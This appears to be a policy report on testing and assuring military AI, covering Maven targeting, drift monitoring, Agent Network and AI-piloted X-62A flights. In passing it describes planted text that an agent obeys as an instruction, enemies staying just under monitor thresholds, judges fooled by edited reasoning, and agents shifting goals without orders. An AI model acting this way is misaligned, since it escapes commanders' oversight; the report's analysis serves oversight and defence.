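The United States used AI for targeting on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Pentagon data show 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Project Maven, the military's AI programme for analysing imagery, reports that it has since increased the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day.

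These figures measure output, not accuracy. The latest public test results that Kane and Chaudhry cite are from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Human analysts scored 84 per cent. Maven's result is not an error rate for the strikes in Iran, because it is two years older than the campaign, measures object recognition rather than the choice of targets, and doesn't include later checks by people.

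Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. Outsiders can't check this from the published figures, but classified records may exist.

An American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, including 120 children. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the evidence so far pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. They cite no official finding that AI caused the strike, so their account is no basis for blaming AI. Investigators should still establish whether any software passed on the outdated information, because databases are part of the targeting system that assessors have to examine.

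The speed of targeting doesn't show whether people checked the targets properly either. At 20 minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes about 333 hours, so 14 reviewers working at any one time could finish in 24 hours, which is feasible for a large headquarters. Intelligence officials have also set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Kane and Chaudhry, which would take about 333 reviewers at any one time at the same pace. An inquiry would therefore need to know how many people reviewed targets and how long they spent on each.

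### The case for speed

The most direct argument for speed is that delay can also cause deaths. If the patrol vessel would have spotted a warship that a tired lookout missed, a ship's crew might die because an official waited for another trial. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that adoption will decide whether the American or Chinese military wins the AI race, and rejects the idea that faster adoption conflicts with responsible use.

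Supporters of rapid fielding also argue that use reveals faults that no test would find. The Department of War wants operators to try AI in the field, give feedback within days and receive updates before the enemy can adapt. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* cites Ukraine's Delta system, which developers have constantly updated during the war, with official approval. It also describes soldiers adopting tools informally, as they did with commercial GPS receivers in the 1990s. Troops may therefore already be using untested tools if the approved system arrives too late.

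Many of the old rules also had little to do with whether a system worked. Before connecting software to a military network, a programme needs an authority to operate, which certifies that the software is secure enough for the network. According to Kane and Chaudhry, getting one can take 12 to 18 months, while developers update frontier models every few months, so reviewers may finish checking a version that is already out of date. Military services are supposed to accept each other's security reviews, but often repeat them in full. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the department's haste, but they also say that many barriers were long overdue for removal.

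They propose giving fast-changing models provisional security approval and then monitoring them continuously, while keeping a separate test of whether the model does what its supplier claims. This division is sensible because a secure model can still mistake a school bus for a missile launcher, and repeating the security review wouldn't reveal that error.

### The case for testing first

The main argument for testing first is that a commander can't plan for a fault nobody knows about. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry write that the batteries ran in a largely automatic mode that had led operators to trust them. A Defense Science Board task force found that operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions failed.

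Kane and Chaudhry argue that language models are even riskier than the Patriot because they are newer and have many more uses. But the Patriot had been tested for decades, so the case also shows that a long test programme can miss how people will behave in combat. It is stronger evidence for better tests with operators than for longer tests in general.

Misplaced reliance is a particular concern with language models because their wrong answers can be fluent and include precise coordinates. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. This wide range is a reason to test each new model instead of relying on results from the last one, although newer models may do better and recalling facts is different from analysing intelligence. The department has more models to test since 1 May 2026, when it expanded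 the list of frontier AI suppliers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

Testing can also speed up adoption. Operators who see a system make an obvious mistake may stop using it, and may not return to it after an update. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, as GAO describes it, aimed to build trust so that forces would adopt AI faster. Involving testers earlier would also help. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the department's weapon-testing and engineering policies, which included earlier tester involvement. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

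### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about measurable quantities. Suppose 50 warships pass through the strait each month, and the navy can either use the recogniser now or spend three more months testing it. Over those three months, lookouts with an error rate of 4 in 100 would misreport 6 of the 150 warships. A system that worked as claimed would misreport 1.5, so the delay would result in 4.5 extra misreports.

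But suppose the system has a hidden fault that raises its error rate to 20 in 100, and that the extra tests would find it. Without those tests, the system would misreport 30 warships, 24 more than the lookouts. If *p* is the probability of such a fault, using the system now leads to fewer expected misreports when:

4.5(1 − *p*) > 24*p*

This is true if *p* is below about 16 per cent. If everyday use exposed the fault after one month and the navy went back to its lookouts, the system would have caused only 8 extra misreports. The navy could then accept a value of *p* up to 36 per cent. So the case for early use is much stronger when the navy can find faults quickly and has kept its lookouts.

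Mistakes may take longer to discover than supporters of speed expect. If 20 in every 1,000 ships are warships and the system reports 1 in 100 warships as civilian, the navy would have to inspect about 5,000 ships reported as civilian to find one such mistake. It would learn more by starting with warships it has identified from other sources and checking how the system labelled them.

The main factual disagreements, and the data that would help to resolve them, are these:

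| Question | Supporters of speed expect | Supporters of prior testing expect | Useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do short tests miss serious faults? | Rarely enough to accept | Often, especially in general-purpose models | Faults found after release, compared with the tests each version had |
| How quickly does use expose a fault? | Within days | Only when someone checks the outcome | Time from the first error to its discovery |
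| What causes most of the delay? | Rules, including those on testing | Shortages of staff, computing power and data as well as rules | Dated records of each stage of a project |
| What does the delay cost? | Lives and military advantage | Often less than fielding a bad system | Performance of the existing method in the same operations |
| Will operators keep using a lightly tested system? | Yes, if it helps them | Less so after visible errors | Usage before and after a known error |

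Defence organisations hold most of these data and may have good reasons not to publish them, but they could still share them with a security-cleared group outside the programmes concerned. The data wouldn't settle how much risk to civilians a commander may accept to protect troops, which is a legal and moral question.

### Slow procurement in Britain

Karner and colleagues heard that some people in British defence also see assurance as slowing them down. JSP 936 is meant to prevent the adoption of AI on weak evidence, whereas the American strategy is based on the concern that officials will wait too long. The ministry also keeps its RAISOs' annual statements private, while the press can read DOT&E's annual report to Congress.

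But Britain's worst delays have come from buying equipment. CSIS found that the ministry took 6.5 years on average to award a large contract, and the navy's 38-day trial would take less than 2 per cent of that time. Cancelling the trial would hardly speed up the project, and would leave the official with no results from testing at sea.

On the ministry's new three-month route for buying software and AI, the same 38 days would take up about two-fifths of the time, so assurance could become a bottleneck. The navy could avoid much of the delay by booking the ships and operators while suppliers prepare their bids, and by testing the leading models before it signs a contract.

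## Keeping evidence valid after fielding

The tests behind a fielding decision cover one version of a system, used by particular people in particular conditions, and all of these can change once the system is in service. *Drift* is a change in a system's behaviour or operating conditions that makes earlier test results a worse guide to current performance. Kapusta and colleagues argue that a system should count as assured only while someone continues to assure it. They want teams to revalidate it at regular intervals or after particular events.

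### Why test results age

Test results can go out of date when a system moves to a new place. Suppose the navy sends its patrol vessel to a second strait, where the fishing boats have tall grey hulls. The model is the same, but the old test images no longer resemble what the vessel's camera records. A new campaign can have the same effect on a much larger system, such as Maven. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven had helped to shorten targeting timelines in the campaign against Iran. The new theatre and faster pace are good reasons to repeat Maven's earlier tests, although the testimony doesn't show that Maven became less accurate.

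Enemies also adapt. In the navy's tests, the model mislabelled about 1 per cent of undisguised warships and 10 per cent of disguised ones. Suppose 50 warships pass each month, and the number in disguise rises from 5 in spring to 25 by autumn. The model's overall error rate for warships would rise from 1.9 to 5.5 per cent, even though its error rate for each group stayed the same.

Suppliers and engineers change systems too. On 1 September 2026 the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, an AI service that already offered Google's Gemini, according to the Air Force Personnel Center. An office that had tested Gemini on its own work would still not know how the other two handle it. Less visible changes also matter, and the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires teams to show that performance is still satisfactory after substantive changes to the system that hosts the AI, such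 as a new processor or operating system. Hardware also changes through wear, for example when salt scratches a lens.

Operators' behaviour may change the most. They might check nearly every label in their first month but only one in five after six months of mostly correct labels, and newcomers will learn this habit from them. The navy's claim that operators correct half of the model's errors could then be false, even though the model still meets its own target.

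### The in-service routine

The routine has seven parts: a baseline, monitoring, thresholds, incident reports, retest triggers, a way to roll back, and an expiry date and owner for each piece of evidence.

The navy needs a baseline to recognise later changes. Before the first patrol, it should record the exact version of the model and all other software, the error rates in each condition, and how often operators correct wrong labels. It should also keep a fixed set of test images that the supplier has never seen, and run the model on them whenever something changes. The US Department of Defense advises programmes to keep test data from all of development. It also warns that AI programmes will have to keep paying for test teams and tools that a conventional programme might cut back after fielding.

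In Britain, JSP 936 requires teams to check that the system is still operating inside its envelope and that its performance is still acceptable. Teams choose an "appropriate" rate for each check. The first check is easy for the patrol vessel, whose instruments measure visibility and distance. The second is harder because the navy seldom learns the true identity of the ships the model has labelled. However, merchant ships broadcast their identity, so software can compare each broadcast with the model's label. Crews can broadcast a false identity, and a model that recognises merchant ships well may still miss warships. The comparison is most useful as an early warning, since a dirty lens or a faulty update would probably affect recognition of both merchant ships and warships.

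Suppose the label disagreed with the broadcast for 4 in 100 merchant ships in the acceptance tests. The navy compares 200 ships a week, so it expects about 8 disagreements, but chance alone will produce more in some weeks. Each alarm means switching off the labels for two days while engineers rerun the fixed test images. If the ships are independent, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Disagreements that trigger an alarm | False alarms a year | Days a year without labels because of false alarms | Chance of an alarm in a given week if the error rate doubles |
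|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or more | 3.1 | 6 | 82% |
| 15 or more | 0.8 | 1.6 | 64% |
| 17 or more | 0.2 | 0.3 | 43% |

With the lowest threshold, the navy would lose six days of labels a year to false alarms. With the highest, it would lose almost none, but would take more than two weeks on average to notice that the error rate had doubled, and would mislabel about 8 extra ships in each weekly sample until then. A threshold of 15 looks like a reasonable compromise. False alarms become more frequent as the navy monitors more measures. Ten independent measures with the same false-alarm rate would produce about eight false alarms a year, and after that many the crew may start to ignore them.

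Some monitoring software updates its baseline automatically as new data arrive. If performance declines slowly, the baseline declines with it and the software never raises an alarm. Richard and colleagues therefore want teams to keep a validated, fixed reference as well. They also warn that an enemy who learns a threshold can exploit it, for example by staying just below it.

Incident reports can reveal problems that the weekly comparison can't, such as a frigate labelled as a trawler. The software should attach the image, label, model version and weather automatically, so that an operator can file a report in a minute. Operators should also report labels they corrected, because the model still got them wrong. A fall in reports may mean that operators have stopped checking labels, rather than that the model is making fewer errors. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, JSP 936 requires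 its users to take it out of use until the appropriate authority has reviewed it.

The team should agree in advance which events require a retest. CSIS similarly proposes writing the triggers for retraining into the contract and making a named person responsible for each decision. The triggers include signs of drift, operators' incident reports, significant changes in the operational environment and new defence policy. CSIS also proposes faster approval for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same setting, than for material changes, such as a new model architecture.

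However, even a routine update can introduce new errors while reducing the total. Suppose the old model made 10 errors on the navy's 1,000 test encounters and the retrained one makes 9. The retrained model may have corrected 8 of the old errors and made 7 new ones, all on small patrol craft. This is why JSP 936 requires teams to test existing behaviour as well as new behaviour after an update. CSIS would also have RAISOs make routine retraining decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's position that RAISOs oversee governance and don't assure individual systems. The programme's technical lead, who sees the weekly figures, would be better placed to decide.

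If an update fails its retest, the navy needs to be able to restore the previous version, which takes more than a saved copy of the model. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an imaginary targeting programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found no clear requirement to link each release to the data, training settings, model weights and other software that produced it. Without those links, a programme may be unable to tell why a release failed or to return confidently to one that worked. Rolling back does not solve every problem. If the enemy has found a new disguise, the old model will probably miss it too, and the navy will have to rely on its lookouts.

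Finally, every piece of evidence needs an expiry date and somebody responsible for renewing it. For the patrol vessel, the register might look like this:

| Evidence | Expires | Events that end it sooner | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 encounters with undisguised warships | After a year | A new model, camera or patrol area | Technical lead |
| 30 watches with planted errors | 1 November | A new screen, longer watches or many new operators | Commander of the operators' unit |
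| Tests of the fog monitor | After a year | Any change to the instruments or onboard software | Vessel's chief engineer |
| Trials with disguised warships | After three months | Intelligence about a new disguise | Fleet intelligence officer |

When evidence expires, its owner should renew it, narrow the claim that depends on it, or tell the fielding authority that the claim is no longer supported. Expiry dates are a matter of judgement. Richard and colleagues say it is still an open question how much change should prompt a new validation or a rollback.

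Of the four levels of support, monitoring is rated *required* in Britain, while numerical thresholds, retraining triggers and expiry dates for evidence are rated only *recommended*. CSIS notes that the monitoring duties in JSP 936 have not yet become concrete contract terms, so suppliers may not be obliged to help with monitoring.

### Agent Network and the eight assumptions

This routine works best for systems that change only when somebody changes them. Agents often change on their own, and the Pentagon has begun to use them for command and control. Its Agent Network, which dates from June 2026, turns intelligence into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central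 and South America. The network builds on Palantir's command-and-control work and on software for coordinating agents from Lumbra, a newer company.

The Department of War says that Agent Network will not select or strike targets autonomously. It promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but the announcement gives no test method, measure or threshold. Because three commands are involved, testers will also need to show that results from one theatre apply in the others.

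Richard and colleagues ask whether existing methods are enough to fulfil such a promise. They use fictional scenarios to show how agents weaken the eight assumptions behind those methods. Two of the scenarios together cover all eight. In one, a planning agent develops options for a campaign over several weeks and delegates parts of the work to other agents. In the other, an allocation agent tracks the units in a theatre and recommends new tasks for them.

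Testers first assume they can sort a system's possible behaviour into classes and sample a few cases from each. The allocation agent might propose moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, or reassigning the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are reassignments, so a tester could put them in the same class and check only the first, even though the second would leave the main force exposed at its most vulnerable moment. Because the agent constructs its actions as it goes, nobody can list all the dangerous ones beforehand.

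Two more assumptions are that testers know what inputs the system will receive and what it will connect to. The allocation agent chooses which logistics feeds and reporting systems to query. If testers change the weather in an exercise, the agent may also consult different sources, so testers can't easily tell which change altered its advice. An enemy can also plant text that the agent retrieves as information but obeys as an instruction. When new units join the force, the agent adds them to its work, so the list of connections that testers approved soon goes out of date.

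Testers also assume that repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process. But two headquarters could give the planning agent the same problem and receive different plans without either making a mistake. Testers make a related assumption that evidence stays current until somebody declares a change to the system. The agent's memory breaks this assumption because the options it produced last week influence those it produces this week. Engineers could prevent this by freezing the memory, but commanders wanted an agent that remembers.

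The sixth assumption is that the system's objective stays fixed. When new intelligence arrives, the planning agent changes its priorities without waiting for an order. It might have understood the intelligence correctly or misunderstood what the commander wants, and the plan could look the same either way. Researchers have proposed several measures of goal drift, but none is standard.

The seventh assumption is that tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole. The planning agent uses separate agents to model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each might return an answer that is sound on its own but assumes the forces will be somewhere different. The mistake appears only when the planning agent combines the answers. Staff officers used to catch such conflicts by talking to each other, but the planning agent has replaced those conversations.

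The last assumption is that a human operator can supervise the system. The allocation agent produces recommendations at a pace the officer does not control, so the officer has the least time to check each one during the most intense fighting.

### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

Suppose the planning agent takes 50 steps to produce a plan, and each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If the steps were independent and any failure spoiled the plan, the agent would succeed in about 60 per cent of runs (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Real steps aren't independent, because each builds on the last, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. All four agents in the table could score 99 per cent in a short test of individual steps.

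| What happens during a run | Calculation | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are independent | 0.99⁵⁰ | 60% |
| The agent's growing memory confuses it, so reliability falls to 98% after step 25 | 0.99²⁵ × 0.98²⁵ | 47% |
| The agent notices and repairs half of its errors | 0.995⁵⁰ | 78% |
| Nine missions in ten are easy (99.9% a step) and one is hard (90.9%) | 0.9 × 0.999⁵⁰ + 0.1 × 0.909⁵⁰ | 86% |

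The last agent has the best average but may be the most dangerous. It completes all 50 steps correctly on less than 1 per cent of hard missions, and commanders are probably most likely to want help with those.

Testers can avoid this calculation by running whole missions and counting the successes, but those runs may not be independent either. Suppose they do 100 runs, 20 from each of five saved memories, and the correlation between the results of runs that share a memory is 0.2. A standard formula divides 100 by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2, or 4.8, so the 100 runs contain about as much information as 21 independent ones. Testers who treated all 100 as independent would report far too much confidence in their result.

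### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues propose replacing a broad claim that an AI system will behave acceptably with ten narrower claims, and they assess the methods that might support each.

| Claim | Methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a defined role and setting | Sample scenarios from a declared set of conditions, as makers of self-driving cars do | An enemy makes military conditions much harder to specify |
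| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if its final answer looks acceptable | Check each step, tool and sequence of actions | Labelling steps is costly, and AI judges are unreliable |
| Rules stop forbidden actions before they happen | Software checks each action against the rules | Many mission goals are too vague to turn into rules |
| Testers can tell drift from normal variation | Run the same task many times, then monitor for larger differences | A good average can hide serious instability |
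| Testers can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was justified | Keep detailed logs, replay runs and alter items in memory | Few deployed systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on the wrong information | Trace and repair every copy | Agents may act on old copies first |
| Testers have measured how the assembled system differs from its parts | Test and attack the whole system in several configurations | The tests cover only chosen scenarios |
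| Testers can observe what agents tell each other | Distort messages and see how the next agent responds | Standard formats for delegation are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin | Insert known faults where one agent hands work to another | Checks at handovers miss errors that look plausible |
| Testers can detect new behaviour that arises from the group | Monitor how the agents coordinate over time | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

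They regard the first four as the most recoverable once the methods mature. Rules that block forbidden actions are the easiest to picture in use. For example, a rule could stop the allocation agent from reassigning a screening unit within two hours of an attack unless the commander approves. That would prevent the dangerous reassignment, but it wouldn't show that the agent's other recommendations were good.

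Telling drift from normal variation takes more runs than people might expect. Suppose the planning agent recommended an attack from the north in 24 of 30 test runs, and a month later it does so in 20 of 30. If the true rate were still 80 per cent, 20 or fewer would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The navy could reasonably investigate, but it couldn't yet say that the agent had drifted. The same problem affects claims about groups of agents. In one 2026 analysis that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

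Using an AI model to judge an agent's steps saves human effort but creates a second system to validate. In one study, researchers changed an agent's recorded reasoning while leaving its actions the same, which raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using such judges to find cases for people to examine, not for certification.

Experimental evidence also supports testing the whole assembly. An attacker who combined two apparently safe models obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent using either model alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack, not a command system, so these rates can't be applied to command systems, but it shows that components that seem safe individually can be unsafe in combination.

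For agents already in service, one proposal is to keep a frozen copy from the acceptance tests and regularly give it a sample of the working agent's tasks. Comparing their answers would show how far accumulated memory had changed the working agent's behaviour, but somebody would still have to judge which answers were better. Rollback is also harder for agents, because restoring the old model without its old memory doesn't restore the system that passed the tests. If engineers restore the old memory as well, the agent loses everything useful it has learned since.

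### Human supervision

The ten claims do not include a claim that people can supervise the agents. Richard and colleagues left it out partly because testing it requires experiments on people, and the test documents they reviewed don't contain suitable methods. Such a claim also depends on the claims about stability, because nobody can tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how often the agent is right.

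The Department of War says that Agent Network keeps commanders "in charge of every decision", but a commander can have the authority to refuse a recommendation without having time to examine it. If the allocation agent made 60 recommendations an hour and an officer needed two minutes to check each one, the officer could check at most 30 an hour, and the rest would wait or go through unexamined.

Research on people who supervise remote vehicles suggests that the time available to intervene is one of the best predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience. Explanations are a less dependable remedy because, although they help in some tasks, they can also increase over-reliance by making wrong answers seem more plausible. Richard and colleagues suggest recording when operators reject recommendations and why. For Agent Network, testers could also plant wrong recommendations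 at different speeds to find the speed at which commanders stop catching them.

### How far the 2026 evidence goes

The argument that agents weaken established tests is stronger than the evidence of how much they weaken them. That evidence comes from public documents and inference, not experiments. Many of the remedies Richard and colleagues propose come from other fields. For example, American medical regulators let manufacturers agree a limited range of device changes with them in advance, but a medical device doesn't face an enemy trying to exploit each change.

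Testers could check the central point about memory by giving the same 100 planning problems to an agent with an empty memory and to an identical one with a month's operational memory, then having officers score the plans without knowing which agent wrote them. If the scores hardly differed, memory would be a smaller problem than argued, at least over a month.

Research published in 2026 supports part of the wider argument, that rules for testing are more developed than rules for retesting. A CSIS brief makes this point about British contracts, but its author, Di Cooke, also co-wrote the study of agents, so the two sources aren't independent. Lugo and Davis provide more independent support. They judged that American guidance explicitly helps with planning AI tests, but only partly specifies how to detect drift, when to retrain and what level of performance to require. They also examined a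 conventional flight-planning program for comparison, and it needed much less of this guidance. However, one author made all the judgements, the programmes were imaginary, and the documents predate the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) found a similar gap in civilian government. Its researchers had a language model sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, using eight configurations and five unchanged repeats. They then used what they learned to examine 37 British and EU documents on assurance. The documents call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. If military programmes do the same, a team could follow all the guidance on testing an agent before fielding and still have no agreed point at which it must retest the agent.

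## Military projects that put assurance into practice

American test pilots have let machine-learning agents fly a modified F-16, an Australian company has worked with lawyers and ethicists to build a targeting aid, and Australian scientists have attacked British and American robotic vehicles to find their weaknesses. Each project involved several organisations that had to agree on what would count as safe, lawful or robust. The F-16 project has by far the fullest public record, including a measured result for one safeguard.

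### The X-62A and its partners

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft, from a Cessna to a 747. The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses it to train students and try out flight controls. AI agents piloted it on 12 flights in December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Agents from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, practised dogfighting, and agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory practised combat beyond visual range, both only against simulated opponents. By September 2023 an agent was dogfighting a real F-16 with a human pilot, The Air Current reports.

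*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) lists 11 partners from government, universities and industry. *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (I-Connect007) and *AI-Piloted Aviation* (Johns Hopkins APL) describe some of their contributions.

| Organisation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Test Pilot School | The aircraft, its test pilots and the research staff who run it |
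| DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory | The two research programmes and their agents |
| Calspan | The system that lets the aircraft imitate others |
| Lockheed Martin | Software that connects an agent to the flight controls |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Simulators, small-scale aircraft and interfaces for installing agents |
| Shield AI | One of the dogfighting agents |

Nobody had shown that the agents could fly safely, so the team relied on older safeguards. The X-62A has "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The pilot can also disconnect the AI at any time. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the team left the trips unchanged for the AI work.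 He rated every test "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

The argument for each flight therefore rested on the trips and the pilot, and needed little evidence about the agent. This let engineers fly immature software, replace one agent with another in minutes and fly an updated agent within hours. It also means a safe flight can't show whether the agent would be safe without the trips.

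Such tests are narrow in scope. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines hazards in a proposed test of a neural network flying one aircraft in formation with another. A human pilot would fly the aircraft into and out of the test range, and the network would take control only inside it. Engineers would plan every scenario and simulate it first. The paper describes this as a subset of what an operational system would require.

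### What the dogfights established

Agents also had to qualify for flight. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes three stages: simulation, tests on aircraft hardware, and supervised flight. Before flying, an agent was expected to shoot down its opponent in more than 90 per cent of offensive matches and lose fewer than 10 per cent of defensive ones. An engagement had to stop if the aircraft dropped below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. Testers can check all of these figures, though a win rate depends heavily on the opponent. Shield AI publishes the thresholds but not its agents' scores, so this report relies on the supplier's word in classing numerical entry criteria as *used*.

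Flight tests exposed faults that simulation had missed. Test pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively before firing its gun, and suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures.

An earlier gap in the simulation rules could have been more serious. In 2020 an agent beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated environment built by Johns Hopkins APL. But Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that the simulations in which AI had beaten human pilots had no rules to keep it within the F-16's structural limits, so an agent could have won with manoeuvres that would have damaged a real aircraft. Engineers added these rules shortly before live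 flights began.

In the live dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Ryan Hefron, who managed the DARPA programme, declined to tell reporters who won, because the results were classified.

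This is encouraging, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The safety trips work automatically, so they may have intervened even though the pilots didn't use their switch. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the agents didn't all fly with the same software. The number of relevant flights is also uncertain, because Kohler gives 21 as the total, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 missions before the dogfights began. The record shows that the team used an independent fallback and that the dogfights ended safely, but not how much the agents' own testing contributed.

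### A measured safeguard

A series of flights in September 2024 provides better evidence about a safeguard. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested software that sits between the pilot and the X-62A's flight controls. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre at that moment, in this case a level 180-degree turn. From this it calculates *h*, the smallest margin the aircraft would have from a limit, and then blends the two sets of commands:

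command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how abruptly the software takes over. Far from a limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the limit, *h* is zero and λ is one, so the backup manoeuvre replaces the pilot's command. In between, the software blends the two commands. For example, if λ is 0.25, the pilot asks for 4 g and the backup turn needs 1.2 g, then the software commands 3.3 g (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1.2).

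Over five flights, the team completed 14 test points, some of them with a pilot trying to break the limits. In one, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the software kept the aircraft between them. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick against a limit of 4 g. The software limits g-forces simply by capping the command, and the aircraft still exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g.

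Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. The small excess over 4 g still matters, because their mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the aircraft, without wind, in which capping the command makes an overshoot impossible. The real aircraft didn't respond exactly as the model did. A team for which 4 g was an absolute limit would have to set the cap lower and show in flight tests that the margin was wide enough.

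This safeguard can be rated *measured*, the highest of the four levels of support, because the recordings show both what the pilot requested and what the aircraft did. This makes it possible to compare the flights with what would probably have happened without the software. The result is narrow, though, because Singletary and colleagues tested their own design, and with a human flying rather than an AI agent. Even if the 14 test points were independent trials of the same thing, 14 successes would not be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 19 per cent.

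### From one aircraft to many

In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that dodge missiles. The project aimed to produce a method for training and evaluating tactical AI, according to Aerospace America. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the students defined the scenario, guided the agents' development and commented on software that monitors how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor could be useful well beyond aircraft, because it would warn a team when its simulated results no longer applied.

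*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts over eight flights. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. The tests addressed one criticism in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that the X-62A had no real-world sensors. That paper also listed contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions beyond air combat as missing, and intercepts over a friendly test range don't fill those gaps.

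A parallel project that month installed a third-party agent and tested stricter rules for keeping the aircraft within limits set by its users. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that military, government and contractor engineers finished all ground testing for both projects within three months.

DARPA and the Air Force have since moved beyond a single special aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, one of a group of converted jets. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School during the dogfights and then managed the DARPA programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat.

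The eventual aim is to fly aircraft with nobody on board, and so without a safety pilot. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* describes an early flight of this kind, which relied on a "multi-layer safety framework". The safety case for an uncrewed aircraft has to rely more on automatic protection, so the measured evidence for software limits may prove more useful than the longer record of safety pilots.

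### Athena AI's legal and ethical framework

Athena AI is an Australian targeting aid made by a small company of the same name. It warns the operator when it detects people or objects that forces must not attack, such as civilians, wounded or surrendering soldiers, and buildings marked with a protected symbol.

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project worked. Trusted Autonomous Systems, a government-funded defence research centre, helped the company design the legal and ethical parts. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios in which commanders had to make hard decisions with little military intelligence, and academics, defence scientists and industry staff reviewed them. Philosophers, lawyers and human-factors specialists then worked out how software might support the laws of war and a force's rules of engagement.

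The team's workshops produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months in light of the neural network's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers. It also keeps a risk matrix that records each ethical risk, the action needed, who is responsible and when they must act. For every network, the team can trace the training data, the settings, the pass requirements and the results on unseen footage.

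Starting legal work this early is unusual. Reviews under Article 36, the treaty duty to check that new weapons are lawful, typically come late in a purchase, when a design is expensive to change. Engineers who learn in the first year that the law treats a wounded soldier differently from a resting one can collect pictures of both. If a lawyer first raises this just before fielding, the team may have to choose between delaying the system and restricting its use.

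A supplier and its advisers used scenario workshops, a risk matrix and early legal review, but the project doesn't show that these practices made Athena more accurate or prevented an unlawful attack. Roberson and colleagues publish no error rates, and they describe testing and evaluation as work still to come, including an independent study of how people perform with the system. Bornstein works for Athena AI, and several co-authors work for the research centre. Roberson and colleagues also report that the project's reputation led to business growth, which is evidence that customers liked the process.

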